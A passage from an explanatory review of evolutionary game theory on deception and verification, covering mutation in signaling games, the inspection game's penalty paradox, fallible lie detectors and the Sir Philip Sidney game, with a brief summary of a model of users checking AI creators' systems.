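dy/dt = −γ·y(1 − y)(2x − 1) + μ(1 − 2y).

Near the centre, the small deviations u and v from one half now follow du/dt = v/2 − 2μu and dv/dt = −γu/2 − 2μv. Mutation acts like friction on the spring described earlier. The population still circles the centre, but its distance from it shrinks as e^(−2μt). With a mutation rate of 1 percent, the distance halves every 35 units of time, which is a little under three cycles when the stakes are equal.

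Larger cycles shrink too. The height of the hill, C = y(1 − y)·[x(1 − x)]^γ, stays constant without mutation. With mutation, its logarithm rises at the rate

μ·[(1 − 2y)²/(y(1 − y)) + γ(1 − 2x)²/(x(1 − x))].

Each term is positive unless its share is exactly one half, so every mixed population moves to the maximum, where half the senders lie and half the receivers believe. A uniform population ends up there too, because mutation immediately brings back the missing strategies. At the maximum, each role wins half the time, whatever the stakes.

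Bauer, Broom and Alonso (2019), in *The Stabilisation of Equilibria in Evolutionary Game Dynamics through Mutation*, studied this effect for games in general. Mutation can make a mixture of all strategies attract nearby populations, which never happens under the replicator equation for separate populations without mutation. They define a mutation limit as a point approached by the rest points with mutation as the mutation rate falls to zero, and show that it does not depend on the details of mutation. In the coin-toss game, the centre is a mutation limit. If senders mutated to truth-telling more often than to lying, the rest point would lie slightly off the centre, but it would move back as mutation became rarer.

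### When mutation outweighs noise

In a finite population, mutation moves the mix of strategies toward the centre, while demographic noise moves it away. In a rough calculation for Vieira and Fontanari's rule with equal stakes, copying near the centre adds about 1/(8N) to the variance of the share of liars in each generation. Mutation reduces every deviation from the centre by a fraction 2μ, which reduces the variance by a fraction of about 4μ. The two effects cancel when the variance is about 1/(32Nμ).

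With 1,000 players per role and a mutation rate of 1 percent, each role has about ten mutants per generation. The share of liars then has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, so it usually stays between 44 and 56 percent. With a mutation rate of one in 10,000, each role has only about one mutant every ten generations, and the formula gives a standard deviation of 56 percentage points. A share can't vary that much, so mutation must be too weak to keep the population near the centre. Noise then carries the population to an edge, and for much of the time everyone in at least one role uses the same strategy.

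The dividing line is therefore around one mutant per role per generation. The population's behaviour depends on Nμ, not on the mutation rate alone, so the order of limits again matters. If the population becomes infinite first and mutation then becomes ever rarer, the population stays at the centre. If N is fixed while mutation becomes ever rarer, the population spends almost all its time at the four corners.

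Receivers win half the time at the centre, and also in the long run at the corners if both roles have the same mutation rate and fixation probability. But a report fully reveals the outcome of the coin toss at the corners and contains no information about it at the centre.

### Mutation in signaling games

Mutation has nearly the opposite effect on information when senders and receivers want the same thing. *Selection-Mutation Dynamics of Signaling Games* (Hofbauer and Huttegger, 2015) analyzes Lewis's original game with three equally likely states, three signals and three acts. Both players succeed if the act matches the state. The signals have no meaning at first, so perfect communication can develop in six ways, one for each assignment of signals to states.

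Under the replicator equation, a population may get stuck with only partial communication. Suppose senders use signal A for states 1 and 2, and either B or C for state 3. Receivers respond to A with act 1 or act 2, and to B or C with act 3. They always succeed in state 3 and half the time in the other two states, for an overall success rate of two-thirds. A sender who used B for state 2 would fail because receivers respond to B with act 3, and a receiver who responded to B with act 2 would fail because senders use B for state 3.

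Selection does not affect how often senders choose B over C, since both work equally well. Hofbauer and Huttegger therefore added the same kind of mutation term as in the equations above. The rest points they found near the states of partial communication were unstable. If the mutation rates in the two roles differ by less than a factor of two, only the rest points near perfect communication are stable. An intuitive reason is that senders may come to use C almost exclusively for state 3, which frees B to signal state 2.

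Their proof covers rest points with a certain symmetry. They conjectured that there are no others, and numerical searches found none. Mutation also slightly lowers payoffs at the stable points, since players occasionally send the wrong signal or misinterpret one.

The result depends on the states being equally likely. In a 2008 paper on the game with two signals, Hofbauer and Huttegger found that almost all populations reach perfect communication when both states are equally likely, but not always when one is more likely. When one state is more likely, a receiver can do fairly well by ignoring the signal and always guessing that state. If receivers ignore signals, senders have no reason to make them informative.

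### How rare is rare enough?

Veller and Hayward estimate how rare mutations must be for their method to work. With N players in each of two roles, a mutant's strategy usually takes at most about N generations to die out or take over. If the mutation rate is μ, about 2Nμ new mutants appear per generation, or 2N²μ over N generations. This number stays below 0.05 if μ is below 0.025/N². For 100 players per role, that limit is 2.5 in a million. At the typical human mutation rate of about one in 100 million per site in the genome, the condition holds for up to about 1,500 individuals.

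This estimate is often stricter than necessary. Lim (2020), in *Stochastic Evolutionary Dynamics of Trust Games with Asymmetric Parameters*, tested the method on a game in which an investor may give money to a trustee. The amount grows before it reaches the trustee, who then decides how much to return. Lim simulated 50 investors and 10 trustees at different mutation rates.

| Mutation rate | Share of time both roles were uniform |
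|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 98% |
| 0.001 | 82% |
| 0.01 | 15% |
| 0.1 | Almost none |

The theory of single populations gives a looser threshold for the mutation rate, 1/(N ln N). For 60 players this is 0.004, which fits these results well. At a mutation rate of 0.01, both roles were uniform 15 percent of the time, and the method still correctly predicted which uniform states were common then.

The trust game is an easier case than the coin-toss game. A trustee always earns more by returning less, so selection among trustees never changes direction. Veller and Hayward warn that in matching pennies, strong selection could keep both roles mixed for so long that new mutants arrive before either role becomes uniform. By analogy with results for single populations, they expect the mutation rate might then have to be as low as e^(−N)/(2√N). With N = 100 players per role, that is about 2 × 10^(−45), lower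 than any real population could have.

The severity of this problem depends on the copying rule. Under pairwise comparison, the coin-toss game stays mixed for a time proportional to N, so the limit of 0.025/N² should be adequate. Under the Moran process, mixed populations can last exponentially long, but Cremer and colleagues' results imply that this matters little for a few hundred players under weak selection.

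The mutation rate is hard to determine for people because a generation in these models is the time between opportunities to copy. Suppose 1,000 sellers each consider copying a rival once a week and try something new on their own once every four years. The mutation rate is then about 0.005 per seller per week, or five mutants per generation, which is enough to keep honest and dishonest sales pitches in use at the same time. In a town with 20 sellers, the same habits would produce one mutant every ten weeks, and all the sellers would often use the same pitch.

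## What changes when checking a signal is costly?

In the coin-toss game, a receiver either trusts or distrusts the report, and the only risk is guessing wrong. Many receivers can instead spend time or money to find out whether a report is true. A buyer can have a mechanic look over a used car, and an editor can phone a source. Checking removes the need to guess, but the time or money is wasted whenever the report was honest.

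The inspection game described earlier is the standard model of this trade-off. Each cell lists the citizen's payoff first and the inspector's second.

| | Inspect | Don't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Crime | g − p, r − k | g, 0 |
| No crime | 0, −k | 0, 0 |

The penalty p exceeds the gain g, so committing a crime is worthwhile only if nobody inspects. The reward r exceeds the inspection cost k, so inspecting is worthwhile only if it uncovers a crime.

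### The penalty paradox

From here on, let x be the share of citizens who commit crimes and y the share of inspectors who inspect. Inspecting earns rx − k on average and not inspecting earns nothing, so inspectors are indifferent when x = k/r. Crime earns g − py on average and obeying the law earns nothing, so citizens are indifferent when y = g/p. The only equilibrium is the mix in which both hold.

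Suppose g and r are 4 and k is 1. With a penalty of 10, 40 percent of inspectors inspect and 25 percent of citizens commit crimes. Raising the penalty to 100 cuts inspection to 4 percent but leaves crime at 25 percent. The average fine per crime is 4 in both cases, which equals the gain from the crime. A heavier penalty doesn't reduce crime because the crime rate depends on what makes inspectors indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting, and inspectors don't pay the penalty. Crime would fall to 12.5 percent, however, if the cost of inspection, k, fell to 0.5.

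The paradox persists even when the population cycles. Ishikawa and Fontanari show that in an infinite population, the share of criminals averages k/r over every closed cycle, whatever the penalty.

### Where the comparison with signals breaks down

A citizen resembles a sender who may cheat, and an inspector resembles a receiver who may check. Cheating leads to more checks, which deter cheating, as one would expect when reports are costly to verify. But an inspector who doesn't inspect earns nothing whether or not there was a crime, while a receiver who believes a lie loses something.

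This difference does not change the form of the incentive to check. If a receiver loses L from an unchecked lie and a check prevents that loss, the payoff from checking is higher than the payoff from not checking by Lx − k. This is the inspector's incentive with L in place of r, so the reward can represent an avoided loss.

The absence of a message is more serious because an inspector has no report to interpret and can't use suspicious reports to decide when to inspect. The game also assumes that inspections never miss a crime or accuse the innocent.

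In *Signaling Games with Costly Monitoring*, Bearman (2023) studies games in which the receiver must give up some payoff to see the sender's message. One example is the beer-quiche game. The sender is strong with probability 90 percent and otherwise weak, and the receiver wants to fight only weak senders. Strong senders prefer beer for breakfast, and weak ones prefer quiche. The sender gets 1 for having the preferred breakfast and 2 for avoiding a fight, while the receiver gets 1 for making the right decision.

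In the beer-quiche game, if the receiver can see the sender's breakfast for free, there is an equilibrium in which every sender drinks beer, because choosing quiche would reveal that a sender is weak. If looking has any cost, a receiver who expects every sender to drink beer won't look. Weak senders can then go back to quiche, which they prefer, and that makes looking worthwhile again. Bearman shows that if the cost is small, there is still a mixed equilibrium in which the receiver looks only some of the time.

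The payoffs determine how often the receiver looks at the signal. A weak sender who eats quiche gets 3 if the receiver doesn't look and 1 if it does, compared with a sure 2 for beer, so the receiver must look half the time to make the two choices equally good. Looking helps the receiver only when a weak sender eats quiche. If looking costs 0.05, half the weak senders must eat quiche for it to be worthwhile, and at 0.08, 80 percent must. A higher cost of looking therefore makes breakfast more revealing of the sender's type. In the inspection game, which covers only the cost of verifying a signal and not the cost of reading one, a higher cost leads to more crime.

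### Crime in a finite population

Ishikawa and Fontanari modeled N citizens and M inspectors who follow the same copying rule as the players in the coin-toss game. A player copies one with a higher payoff with probability equal to the payoff difference divided by Δ, a constant that both roles share. In this model, Δ is the largest of g, p − g, k and r − k.

With a penalty of 400 and the other payoffs as before, Δ is 396. A punished criminal who observes a law-abiding citizen always switches. A law-abiding citizen who observes an unpunished criminal switches 1 percent of the time. An inspector who inspected in vain and observes another who stayed at home switches 0.25 percent of the time.

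In very large populations, this rule leads to the equations

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(g − py)/Δ

dy/dt = (N/M)·y(1 − y)(rx − k)/Δ.

The ratio N/M appears because each step involves one player from each role. With ten citizens per inspector, an inspector gets ten opportunities to copy for every one that a citizen gets. The population follows closed loops on which the quantity

[y^g·(1 − y)^(p − g)]^(M/N) · x^k·(1 − x)^(r − k)

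stays constant.

In a finite population, the first strategy to disappear decides the rest.

| First strategy to disappear | What happens next | Final state |
|---|---|---|
| Crime | Inspections find nothing and stop | No crime, no inspection |
| Not inspecting | Every criminal loses, so crime dies out | No crime, full inspection |
| Inspecting | Crime always pays and takes over | Universal crime, unpunished |
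| Obeying the law | Inspection always pays and takes over | Universal crime, always punished |

Ishikawa and Fontanari ran 100,000 simulations for each setting, with 1,000 citizens, 100 inspectors and an even mix of strategies in both roles at the start. As mentioned earlier, very high penalties nearly always eliminated crime. Crime also died out when the penalty was barely above the gain, and it survived most often at moderate penalties.

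The loop equation helps explain why. The next table lists the low points of the loop that starts from the same even mix, again with g = r = 4 and k = 1.

| Penalty | Fewest criminals (of 1,000) | Fewest inspecting (of 100) | Fewest not inspecting (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 71 | 12 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 78 | 5 | 15 |
| 40 | 15 | 0.03 | 43 |
| 400 | Far below 1 | Far below 1 | About 50 |

With a penalty of 5, a criminal who is caught loses only 1, so crime declines slowly even when most inspectors inspect. As long as more than a quarter of citizens are criminals, inspecting gives a higher payoff than not inspecting, and because inspectors change strategy quickly, nearly all of them inspect. The last one who doesn't inspect soon disappears. Every crime then brings the criminal a small loss, and crime slowly dies out.

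With a penalty of 40, punishment works faster. The number of citizens committing crime falls to about 15, and inspectors then find too little crime to cover the cost of inspecting. Inspection keeps declining while crime recovers and disappears before crime is common enough to make inspecting worthwhile, after which nothing stops crime from taking over. With a penalty of 10, the first loop leaves a few players of every type, but inspecting comes closest to extinction, so it is probably the first strategy to disappear once chance has widened the loop.

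At a penalty of 400, both crime and inspection would fall far below one player, but crime would do so first. Punished criminals switch at once, while inspectors hardly ever change, so half the inspectors are still inspecting when the last criminal gives up crime. On the first loop, the minimum number of criminals falls to one at a penalty of about 83.

Very high and very light penalties can both eliminate crime, but inspection stops afterward only when penalties are very high. When they are very light, all 100 inspectors keep carrying out costly inspections that find nothing. Whoever bears that cost might not consider the outcome a success.

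The absolute size of the penalty matters as well as the ratio of gain to penalty (g/p). When Ishikawa and Fontanari held the penalty at 10 and reduced the gain, crime did not reliably die out, even though g/p fell as low as it does under very high penalties. A penalty of 10 is too small to make citizens change much faster than inspectors.

Light penalties seem to succeed only in a game where checking responds to the amount of cheating. *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling* models agents who are willing to punish those who have deceived them. It reports the more familiar pattern, in which sufficiently harsh punishment makes signals reliable and milder punishment lets deception persist.

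### Very few inspectors

When there are very few inspectors per citizen, inspectors change their behavior so much faster than citizens do that the starting crime rate determines the outcome. Suppose k/r is 25 percent. If 10 percent of citizens are criminals at first, inspectors lose 0.6 per inspection on average, so they all stop inspecting before the crime rate has changed much. Crime then goes unpunished and spreads to everyone. If 30 percent are criminals at first, inspectors gain 0.2 per inspection on average, so they all start inspecting and crime dies out.

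A town that starts with little crime thus ends up with only criminals, while one that starts with more crime ends up with none. This happens for the same reason as in the coin-toss game, where the slower role can end up with its initially rarer strategy because the faster role settles first. In simulations with starting crime rates of 10, 30, 50 and 80 percent, Ishikawa and Fontanari found that the outcome depended on the starting rate only when inspectors were scarce. The most extreme case had just two inspectors, too few for this explanation to apply exactly.

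In this infinite-population limit, the penalty affects only how fast crime cycles. If half the citizens are criminals at first, crime cycles between 8 and 50 percent under any penalty, but raising the penalty from 10 to 100 lengthens each cycle from about 6 to 61 units of time. In one unit, each citizen gets one opportunity to copy on average.

Ishikawa and Fontanari compare this to the classical paradox because the penalty again doesn't affect the outcome. But this holds only if the penalty stays fixed while inspectors become scarcer. In the loop formula, the penalty appears only multiplied by M/N, so a penalty of 4,000 with one inspector per 100 citizens would push crime about as close to zero as a penalty of 400 with one inspector per ten.

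The argument also requires inspectors to learn quickly when they are scarce. This is reasonable if they learn from every inspection, because each inspector then has far more experience than any citizen. If inspectors reviewed their habits only as often as citizens do, the factor N/M would disappear from the equations.

A lone inspector may also plan ahead instead of copying others. *Inspection games with long-run inspectors* (Andreozzi, 2010) analyzes such an inspector facing a population of would-be criminals with limited rationality. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) also pairs one inspector with a large population of citizens who imitate one another. *Evolutionary inspection and corruption games* adds a limited budget and imperfect inspections. An inspector who expects crime to return has a reason to keep inspecting at a temporary loss, which could prevent criminals from taking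 over.

### Does the high-penalty result hold up?

The outcome depends heavily on the shared constant Δ, which Ishikawa and Fontanari chose so that the speed of change reflects the relative strength of selection in the two roles. A penalty of 400 makes Δ large, which greatly slows inspectors, while punished criminals still switch at full speed.

Suppose instead that we divide each role's payoff differences by the largest difference in that role, which is 396 for citizens and 3 for inspectors. Inspectors then change 132 times as fast as before, while citizens change at the same rate as before. From the same even start, the loop never takes crime below about 63 of the 1,000 citizens, but inspection falls far below one inspector while crime slowly recovers. Inspection would therefore probably disappear first, leaving universal crime, whereas the same penalty almost always eliminated crime in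 the simulations.

The result for light penalties depends less on using a shared constant. With a penalty of 5, the shared constant is 4, and separate constants would be 4 for citizens and 3 for inspectors. Separate constants would make inspectors only slightly faster and bring those who don't inspect even closer to extinction.

Which scaling is more realistic depends on what drives people to change their behavior. A heavy fine may well prompt a faster reaction than a fruitless inspection. But it is hard to see why higher fines for citizens should make inspectors slower to abandon fruitless inspections, unless both groups judge payoffs on a common scale.

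The starting point also matters, even when inspectors are not especially scarce. At a penalty of 400, the equilibrium share of inspectors who inspect is 1 percent, but the simulations began with 50 percent. If only one of the 100 inspectors inspected at first, at least 80 criminals would remain throughout the loop, and inspection would probably disappear before crime did. The high-penalty result therefore applies better to a sudden increase in penalties while inspections are still common than to a town where they have long been rare.

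Mutation undermines the result more generally. As in the coin-toss game under the same copying rule, every favored mutant takes over, so rare mutation leads through all four uniform states in turn:

1. In a town with no crime and no inspection, a criminal appears and crime takes over.
2. An inspector then starts inspecting, and inspection takes over.
3. A citizen gives up crime, and the others follow.
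4. An inspector stops inspecting, and the others follow.

If all players mutate at the same rate, the 1,000 citizens produce ten times as many mutants as the 100 inspectors. The two states that only a mutant inspector can end therefore last ten times as long as the other two. The town spends about 45 percent of the time with universal, unpunished crime, 45 percent with full inspection and no crime, and 4.5 percent in each of the other two states. The long-run crime rate is now one half instead of k/r, but the penalty still has no effect on it.

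With more frequent mutation, a large population can instead settle near the mixed equilibrium, as in the coin-toss game, and crime returns to about k/r. *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* (Song, Sarkadi and Han, 2026) reports a similar result in a game where investigators pay to verify what others tell them. With rare mutation, penalties for exposed deceivers changed the mix of strategies but did not end the cycle.

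Without mutation, finite populations can make penalties matter, but even the direction of the effect depends on how fast inspectors react and where the population starts. This result is weaker than the resolution of the paradox that Ishikawa and Fontanari claim.

### Trust as less frequent checking

People who deal with each other repeatedly can save money by checking less after good experiences, which is how *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines trust. Its model has 100 users of AI systems and 100 creators, who interact over ten rounds. A safe system adds 4 to the user's payoff per round, while an unsafe one subtracts 0.8. Creators gain 4 whenever a user adopts their system, and making it safe reduces their payoff by 0.5.

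Some users always adopt and never check, and others never adopt. The rest check and stop adopting if the system proves unsafe. Among these, a trusting user checks a safe creator in the first three rounds and then only a quarter of the time. This averages 4.75 checks over ten rounds, compared with ten for a user who always checks.

A small share of users who check can be enough to give creators a reason to build safe systems. Suppose the punishment for an unsafe system is 0.1. A safe creator then earns 3.5 per round from either type of adopter. An unsafe one earns 3.9 from a user who never checks, but only 0.39 from one who checks, because that user leaves after the first of the ten rounds. Creators therefore earn more by being safe as long as more than about 11 percent of adopters check. But checking lowers a user's payoff, and users who never check get the same protection without that loss,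 so checking tends to decline while creators are safe.

In the infinite-population version with this punishment, creators came to make only safe systems when the cost of checking was low. At a cost of 0.5 per check, vigilance and safety rose and fell in cycles. At a cost of 1, users eventually stopped adopting systems and creators stopped making safe ones.

Bashir and colleagues used the rare-mutation method for finite populations. Strategies that reduce checking after consistent experience were most common when a check cost less than about 0.2. At higher costs, users mostly either adopted without checking or did not adopt, and stronger punishment favored adoption.

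Here, a creator is punished whenever a user adopts its unsafe system, whether or not that user checks. Once the punishment exceeds the 0.5 that making a system safe takes off a creator's payoff, safe systems give creators a higher payoff even among users who never check. In the inspection game, no penalty can deter crime when nobody inspects, because criminals are punished only if they are inspected.

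### Detectors that make mistakes

Real checks miss some lies and wrongly flag some true reports. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, add a fallible detector to a game with two states and opposed interests, much like the coin-toss game. The receiver sees the sender's message and whether an alarm sounded, which happens more often for lies than for true messages. The detector is free, so the model shows the effect of errors separately from that of cost. The paper assumes rational players who know the detector's error rates, and it solves for equilibria instead of tracking a population over time.

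The sender's message never fully reveals the state in equilibrium, because if it did, the receiver would always guess right. If one state is much more likely than the other, the receiver ignores the message and the alarm and guesses that state. The detector matters when the two states are closer to equally likely.

Suppose a receiver believes a message unless its lie detector sounds an alarm, in which case the receiver believes the opposite. It then guesses wrong if the detector misses a lie or raises a false alarm about a true message. A sender who wants the receiver to guess wrong should therefore lie if misses are more common than false alarms, and tell the truth if false alarms are more common.

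Three detectors illustrate this for a fair coin and equal stakes in both states. Each has an alarm rate 60 percentage points higher for lies than for true messages. The last two columns follow from the equilibrium formulas of Pawlick and colleagues.

| Detector | Lies flagged | True messages flagged | Messages that are true | Wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 90% | 30% | 87.5% | 25% |
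| Balanced | 80% | 20% | Anywhere from 20% to 80% | 20% |
| Conservative | 70% | 10% | 12.5% | 25% |

If the receiver trusted every alarm from the aggressive detector, senders would always tell the truth and every alarm would be false. In equilibrium, the receiver therefore disbelieves only five out of six flagged messages. It is then wrong about a quarter of true messages and a quarter of false ones, so its success no longer depends on how often the sender lies. With the conservative detector, the receiver disbelieves all flagged messages and one in six unflagged ones.

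Pawlick and colleagues proved that, when the stakes are equal in both states and the equilibrium is unique, at least half of all messages are true with aggressive detectors and at most half with conservative ones. Yet in the table, receivers guess equally well with the aggressive and conservative detectors, and better with the balanced one. Pawlick and colleagues also found this advantage more generally in numerical experiments. Receivers aren't necessarily better informed when a larger share of messages is honest, just as a truth teller in the coin-toss game can mislead a receiver who disbelieves the message.

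A fallible detector would not stop the cycle in an evolving population either. If all receivers followed the aggressive detector, truth-telling would spread among senders. Once every sender told the truth, receivers who ignored the detector and believed every message would always be right, while those who followed it would be right 70 percent of the time. Believers would spread, lying would benefit senders again, and the detector would become useful again. If using the detector lowered receivers' payoffs, they would have even more reason to give it up while senders were honest.

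Better detection can also help the deceiver. In an example from network security, a defender adds either a real system or a honeypot (a decoy meant to attract attackers) to a network. The defender can disguise either kind, and an attacker who sees signs of a disguise must decide whether to attack. When only 10 percent of systems are honeypots, an attacker with a poor detector ignores it and attacks everything. An attacker with a better detector uses the evidence and sometimes withdraws. This helps the defender, because losing a real system is much worse than failing to trap an attacker. But when 40 percent of systems are honeypots, the defender does best against an attacker with the poorest detector.

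*Costly hide and seek pays* (2014) found comparable reversals in an evolutionary prisoner's dilemma where some cooperators try to identify defectors to avoid exploitation, and some defectors incur a cost to pass as cooperators. Better identification did not always favor cooperation, and deceit sometimes did better when it cost more. These effects came from cycles in which each strategy beats one rival and loses to another. In such a cycle, a change that directly hurts a strategy can help it overall by hurting its rival more.

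## What happens when senders and receivers share some interests?

In the coin-toss game, one side's win is always the other's loss, but many senders and receivers share some interests. A hungry chick and its parent both lose if the chick starves, and two rivals for a territory both lose if they injure each other. When interests overlap, chance can help communication as well as disrupt it.

### Full agreement

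Interests coincide completely if both players gain whenever the receiver understands the sender. *Finite populations choose an optimal language* (Pawlowitsch, 2007) studies this case in a single population where everyone sends and receives equally often. A player's code specifies which sign the player sends for each object and which object the player infers from each sign. When two players meet, their payoff is the expected number of objects they convey correctly, averaged over both directions. With three objects and three signs, a perfect code gives each object its own sign and has a payoff of 3.

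An infinite population can get stuck with partial communication. Suppose everyone uses signs 1 and 2 equally often for the first object and sign 3 for both of the others. Listeners who get sign 3 guess between the second and third objects. Players using this code score 2 with each other. A single player who switches to a perfect code, with signs 1, 2 and 3 for the first, second and third objects, scores only 1.5 with the others. The perfect code does better only once more than about a quarter of the population uses it, so in an infinite population a small number of mutants using it die out.

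In a finite population of N players, a mutant that is neither better nor worse than the rest takes over with probability 1/N. Pawlowitsch therefore asks whether a mutant code's chance is above or below 1/N. Let a be the payoff when two mutants meet and d the payoff when two residents meet. When a mutant meets a resident, the mutant gets b and the resident gets c. For the Moran process with weak selection, Martin Nowak and colleagues had shown in 2004 that the mutant's chance exceeds 1/N if

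a(N − 2) + b(2N − 1) > c(N + 1) + d(2N − 4).

With common interests, b equals c, and for three or more players the condition reduces to

a + b > 2d.

In other words, what mutants gain by meeting each other, a − d, must exceed what they lose by meeting residents, d − b. In the example, selection favors the perfect code because 3 + 1.5 is more than 4, and it opposes a return to the inferior code because 2 + 1.5 is less than 6.

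Demographic noise, also called drift, makes this possible because the perfect code is at a disadvantage only while it is rare. If a run of lucky reproductions carries it past a quarter of the population, selection spreads it through the rest.

Pawlowitsch's other examples point to an easier route. Selection does not affect the choice between two synonyms, so the use of signs 1 and 2 drifts. Listeners' guesses about sign 3 drift for the same reason. By chance, everyone may come to use only sign 1 for the first object and to read sign 3 as the third. A player with the perfect code then scores 2 with the others, the same as they score with each other, and does better once it meets another player with that code. An infinite population has no drift, so it never reaches this point.

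Pawlowitsch proved that perfect codes are the only ones against which every mutant has less than a 1/N chance of taking over the population. A perfect code has the highest possible score, so two mutants cannot do better together than two residents (a ≤ d), and a mutant paired with a resident does worse (b < d). For every other code, she constructed a mutant that selection favors. If the code has synonyms, for example, the mutant keeps one of them for the original object and uses the other for an object that listeners had often misunderstood. Two such mutants convey one more object than two residents do, while a mutant and a resident fall short of two residents by less than one object.

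The proof requires selection to be weak relative to population size. With a selection strength of 0.1, the perfect code in the example has a 1.1 percent chance of taking over a population of 100, slightly above the 1 percent it would have without selection. In a population of 1,000, its chance is about one in 60,000, because it must spread by luck to about 250 players while selection works against it. Large populations therefore depend on drift between synonyms.

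The word "choose" in Pawlowitsch's title is also a little strong, because any code can take over by chance and selection only changes the odds. Selection also doesn't favor one perfect code over another. Two codes that swap the signs for two objects score 3 among their own users and 1 with each other, so each resists invasion by the other, and which one a population uses depends on its history.

Learners can get stuck with an inferior code if their behavior changes less and less over time. In *Some dynamics of signaling games*, Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues describe a sender and a receiver who draw their choices from urns and, after each success, add a ball of the color they drew. With two equally likely states and two signals, they are certain to arrive at a perfect code. With more states and signals, they may end up with more than one signal for one state and a single signal for two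 others. Each new ball matters less as the urns fill up, so chance becomes less likely to move them away from a bad code.

### The Sir Philip Sidney game

The standard model of partly shared interests is the Sir Philip Sidney game, which the biologist John Maynard Smith introduced in 1991. It is named after the Elizabethan poet who, while wounded, is said to have given his water to another soldier whose need was greater. In the game, the sender is either needy or healthy and can send a signal at a cost c. The receiver has a resource and decides whether to donate it without knowing the sender's condition.

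In *Honesty and deception in populations of selfish, adaptive individuals*, Catteeuw and Manderick describe the payoffs as chances of survival. A sender who gets the resource is sure to survive. Without it, a needy sender dies and a healthy one survives with probability V. Signaling multiplies the sender's chance of survival by 1 − c. The receiver is sure to survive if it keeps the resource and survives with probability S if it donates it. Because the players are relatives, each one's payoff is its own chance of survival plus r times the other's, where r is their relatedness.

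Honest signaling means that senders signal only when needy and receivers donate only in response to a signal. It is stable if nobody gains by departing from it, which requires four conditions:

- A needy sender gains by signaling: c < 1 − r(1 − S).
- A healthy sender loses by signaling: c > 1 − V − r(1 − S).
- A receiver gains by donating to a sender who signals: r(1 − c) > 1 − S.
- A receiver loses by donating to a silent sender: r(1 − V) < 1 − S.

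Suppose the players are full siblings, so r is 0.5, and S and V are both 0.8. When the sender is needy, both players want the receiver to donate. When the sender is healthy, it still wants the resource, but the receiver does better by keeping it. Honest signaling is stable for any signal cost between 0.1 and 0.6. Below that range, healthy senders also signal. Above it, a needy sender benefits too little from the donation to make up for the receiver's sacrifice.

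This is a version of Amotz Zahavi's 1975 handicap principle, that signals between parties with conflicting interests can be honest only if they are costly. Biologists still dispute the principle. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025), in *A general signalling theory*, argue that trade-offs explain honest signals better than costs or handicaps do.

### Stable but hard to reach

The four conditions show whether honest signaling would last, but not whether a population would ever adopt it. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* tested how often populations adopt it in 1,000 random versions of the game in which costly honest signaling was an equilibrium, using the replicator equation and 1,000 random starting populations for each. In almost half of the versions, only a tiny share of the starting populations ended up signaling honestly.

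Signaling is even less likely to emerge in populations that start out silent. In *The Effects of Finite Populations and Selection on the Emergence of Signaling*, Harrington, Ozisik and Pollack started infinite populations with 97 percent of senders never signaling and 97 percent of receivers never donating. They tried a million sets of payoffs for which honest signaling was an equilibrium, and the population reached it within 1,000 generations in only 0.27 percent of cases. A reversed code, in which senders signal when healthy and receivers donate to the silent, emerged more often, in 6.3 percent of the payoff sets that allowed it.

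*Evolutionary stability of honest signaling in finite populations* (2013) found honest signaling much less often than studies of infinite populations had. Increasing the population size had much the same effect as strengthening selection, because differences in fitness mattered more in larger populations. Stability was also a poor predictor of what evolved, since honest signaling was sometimes the most common strategy even when it was not stable.

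Catteeuw and Manderick found a similar mismatch among individuals who learn. They simulated 100 individuals, each playing about 10,000 rounds as a sender and 10,000 as a receiver, and averaged the results over 100 simulations. The learners kept a running estimate of each action's payoff, usually chose the action with the highest estimate, and experimented 1 percent of the time. With S and V at 0.8 and half the senders healthy, honest signaling was absent from most of the region where it is stable. It emerged mainly near the lowest relatedness at which it can be stable, with r about 0.24 and c about 0.15.

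In much of the remaining region, senders never signaled and receivers always donated, which saves the cost of signaling and can be better for both sides. For siblings and a signal cost of 0.3, honest signaling gives senders an average payoff of 1.2 and receivers 1.275, compared with 1.4 and 1.3 when senders stay silent and receivers always donate. Catteeuw and Manderick never observed honest signaling where another equilibrium made at least one side better off and neither worse off. *Maynard Smith revisited*, another study of learning agents, also reports that over a range of payoffs, agents learned to donate without waiting for a signal.

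### Partly honest signals

Communication can still persist when signaling reduces a sender's fitness too little to keep senders honest. In a hybrid equilibrium, needy senders always signal, some healthy senders bluff by doing the same, and receivers donate in response to only some signals. Simon Huttegger and Kevin Zollman described such equilibria for the Sir Philip Sidney game in 2010.

The two proportions keep each other in place, as in the inspection game. There must be just enough bluffing to make receivers indifferent between donating and keeping, and just enough donating to make healthy senders indifferent between bluffing and silence. If a share p of senders are healthy, the share of healthy senders who bluff is

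(1 − p)[r(1 − c) − (1 − S)] / (p[(1 − S) − r(1 − c)(1 − V)]),

and the share of signals that bring a donation is

cV / [(1 − c)(1 − V) − r(1 − S)].

With r = 0.25, c = 0.1, S = V = 0.8 and half the senders healthy, 16 percent of healthy senders bluff and 62 percent of signals succeed. If signals cost less, receivers respond to fewer of them. If the cost rises to 0.15, the formula gives a success rate of 100 percent, and honest signaling becomes stable.

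Catteeuw and Manderick's learners also ended up partly honest at these payoffs, but healthy senders bluffed about half the time and receivers donated in response to about 90 percent of signals. The way they learned probably explains the difference. Donating in response to a signal always gives a receiver 1.025, while keeping the resource gives 1 if the sender was needy and 1.18 if it was bluffing. A receiver that meets several needy senders in a row will underestimate the payoff from keeping. It then rarely tries keeping again, so it is slow to correct the mistake, and senders can bluff more and still receive donations.

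Hybrid equilibria seem easier to reach than honest ones. Harrington and colleagues found that populations that started mostly silent reached hybrid equilibria in 1.29 percent of the payoff sets that allowed them, nearly five times the rate for honest signaling. Hybrid equilibria may also fit real signals better. Huttegger and colleagues note that experiments and field studies generally find signal costs too low for the handicap principle, while hybrid equilibria need only low costs. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* describes a laboratory experiment by Rubin and colleagues in which partly informative communication also developed.

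### Do hybrid equilibria survive noise?

Under the replicator equation, a population near a hybrid equilibrium behaves much like one in the coin-toss game. Bluffing spreads while receivers trust signals. Receivers then stop donating, so bluffing lowers a sender's payoff, and trust returns as honest senders become more common again. If the population contains only honest senders, bluffers, trusting receivers and receivers who never donate, these changes follow closed loops.

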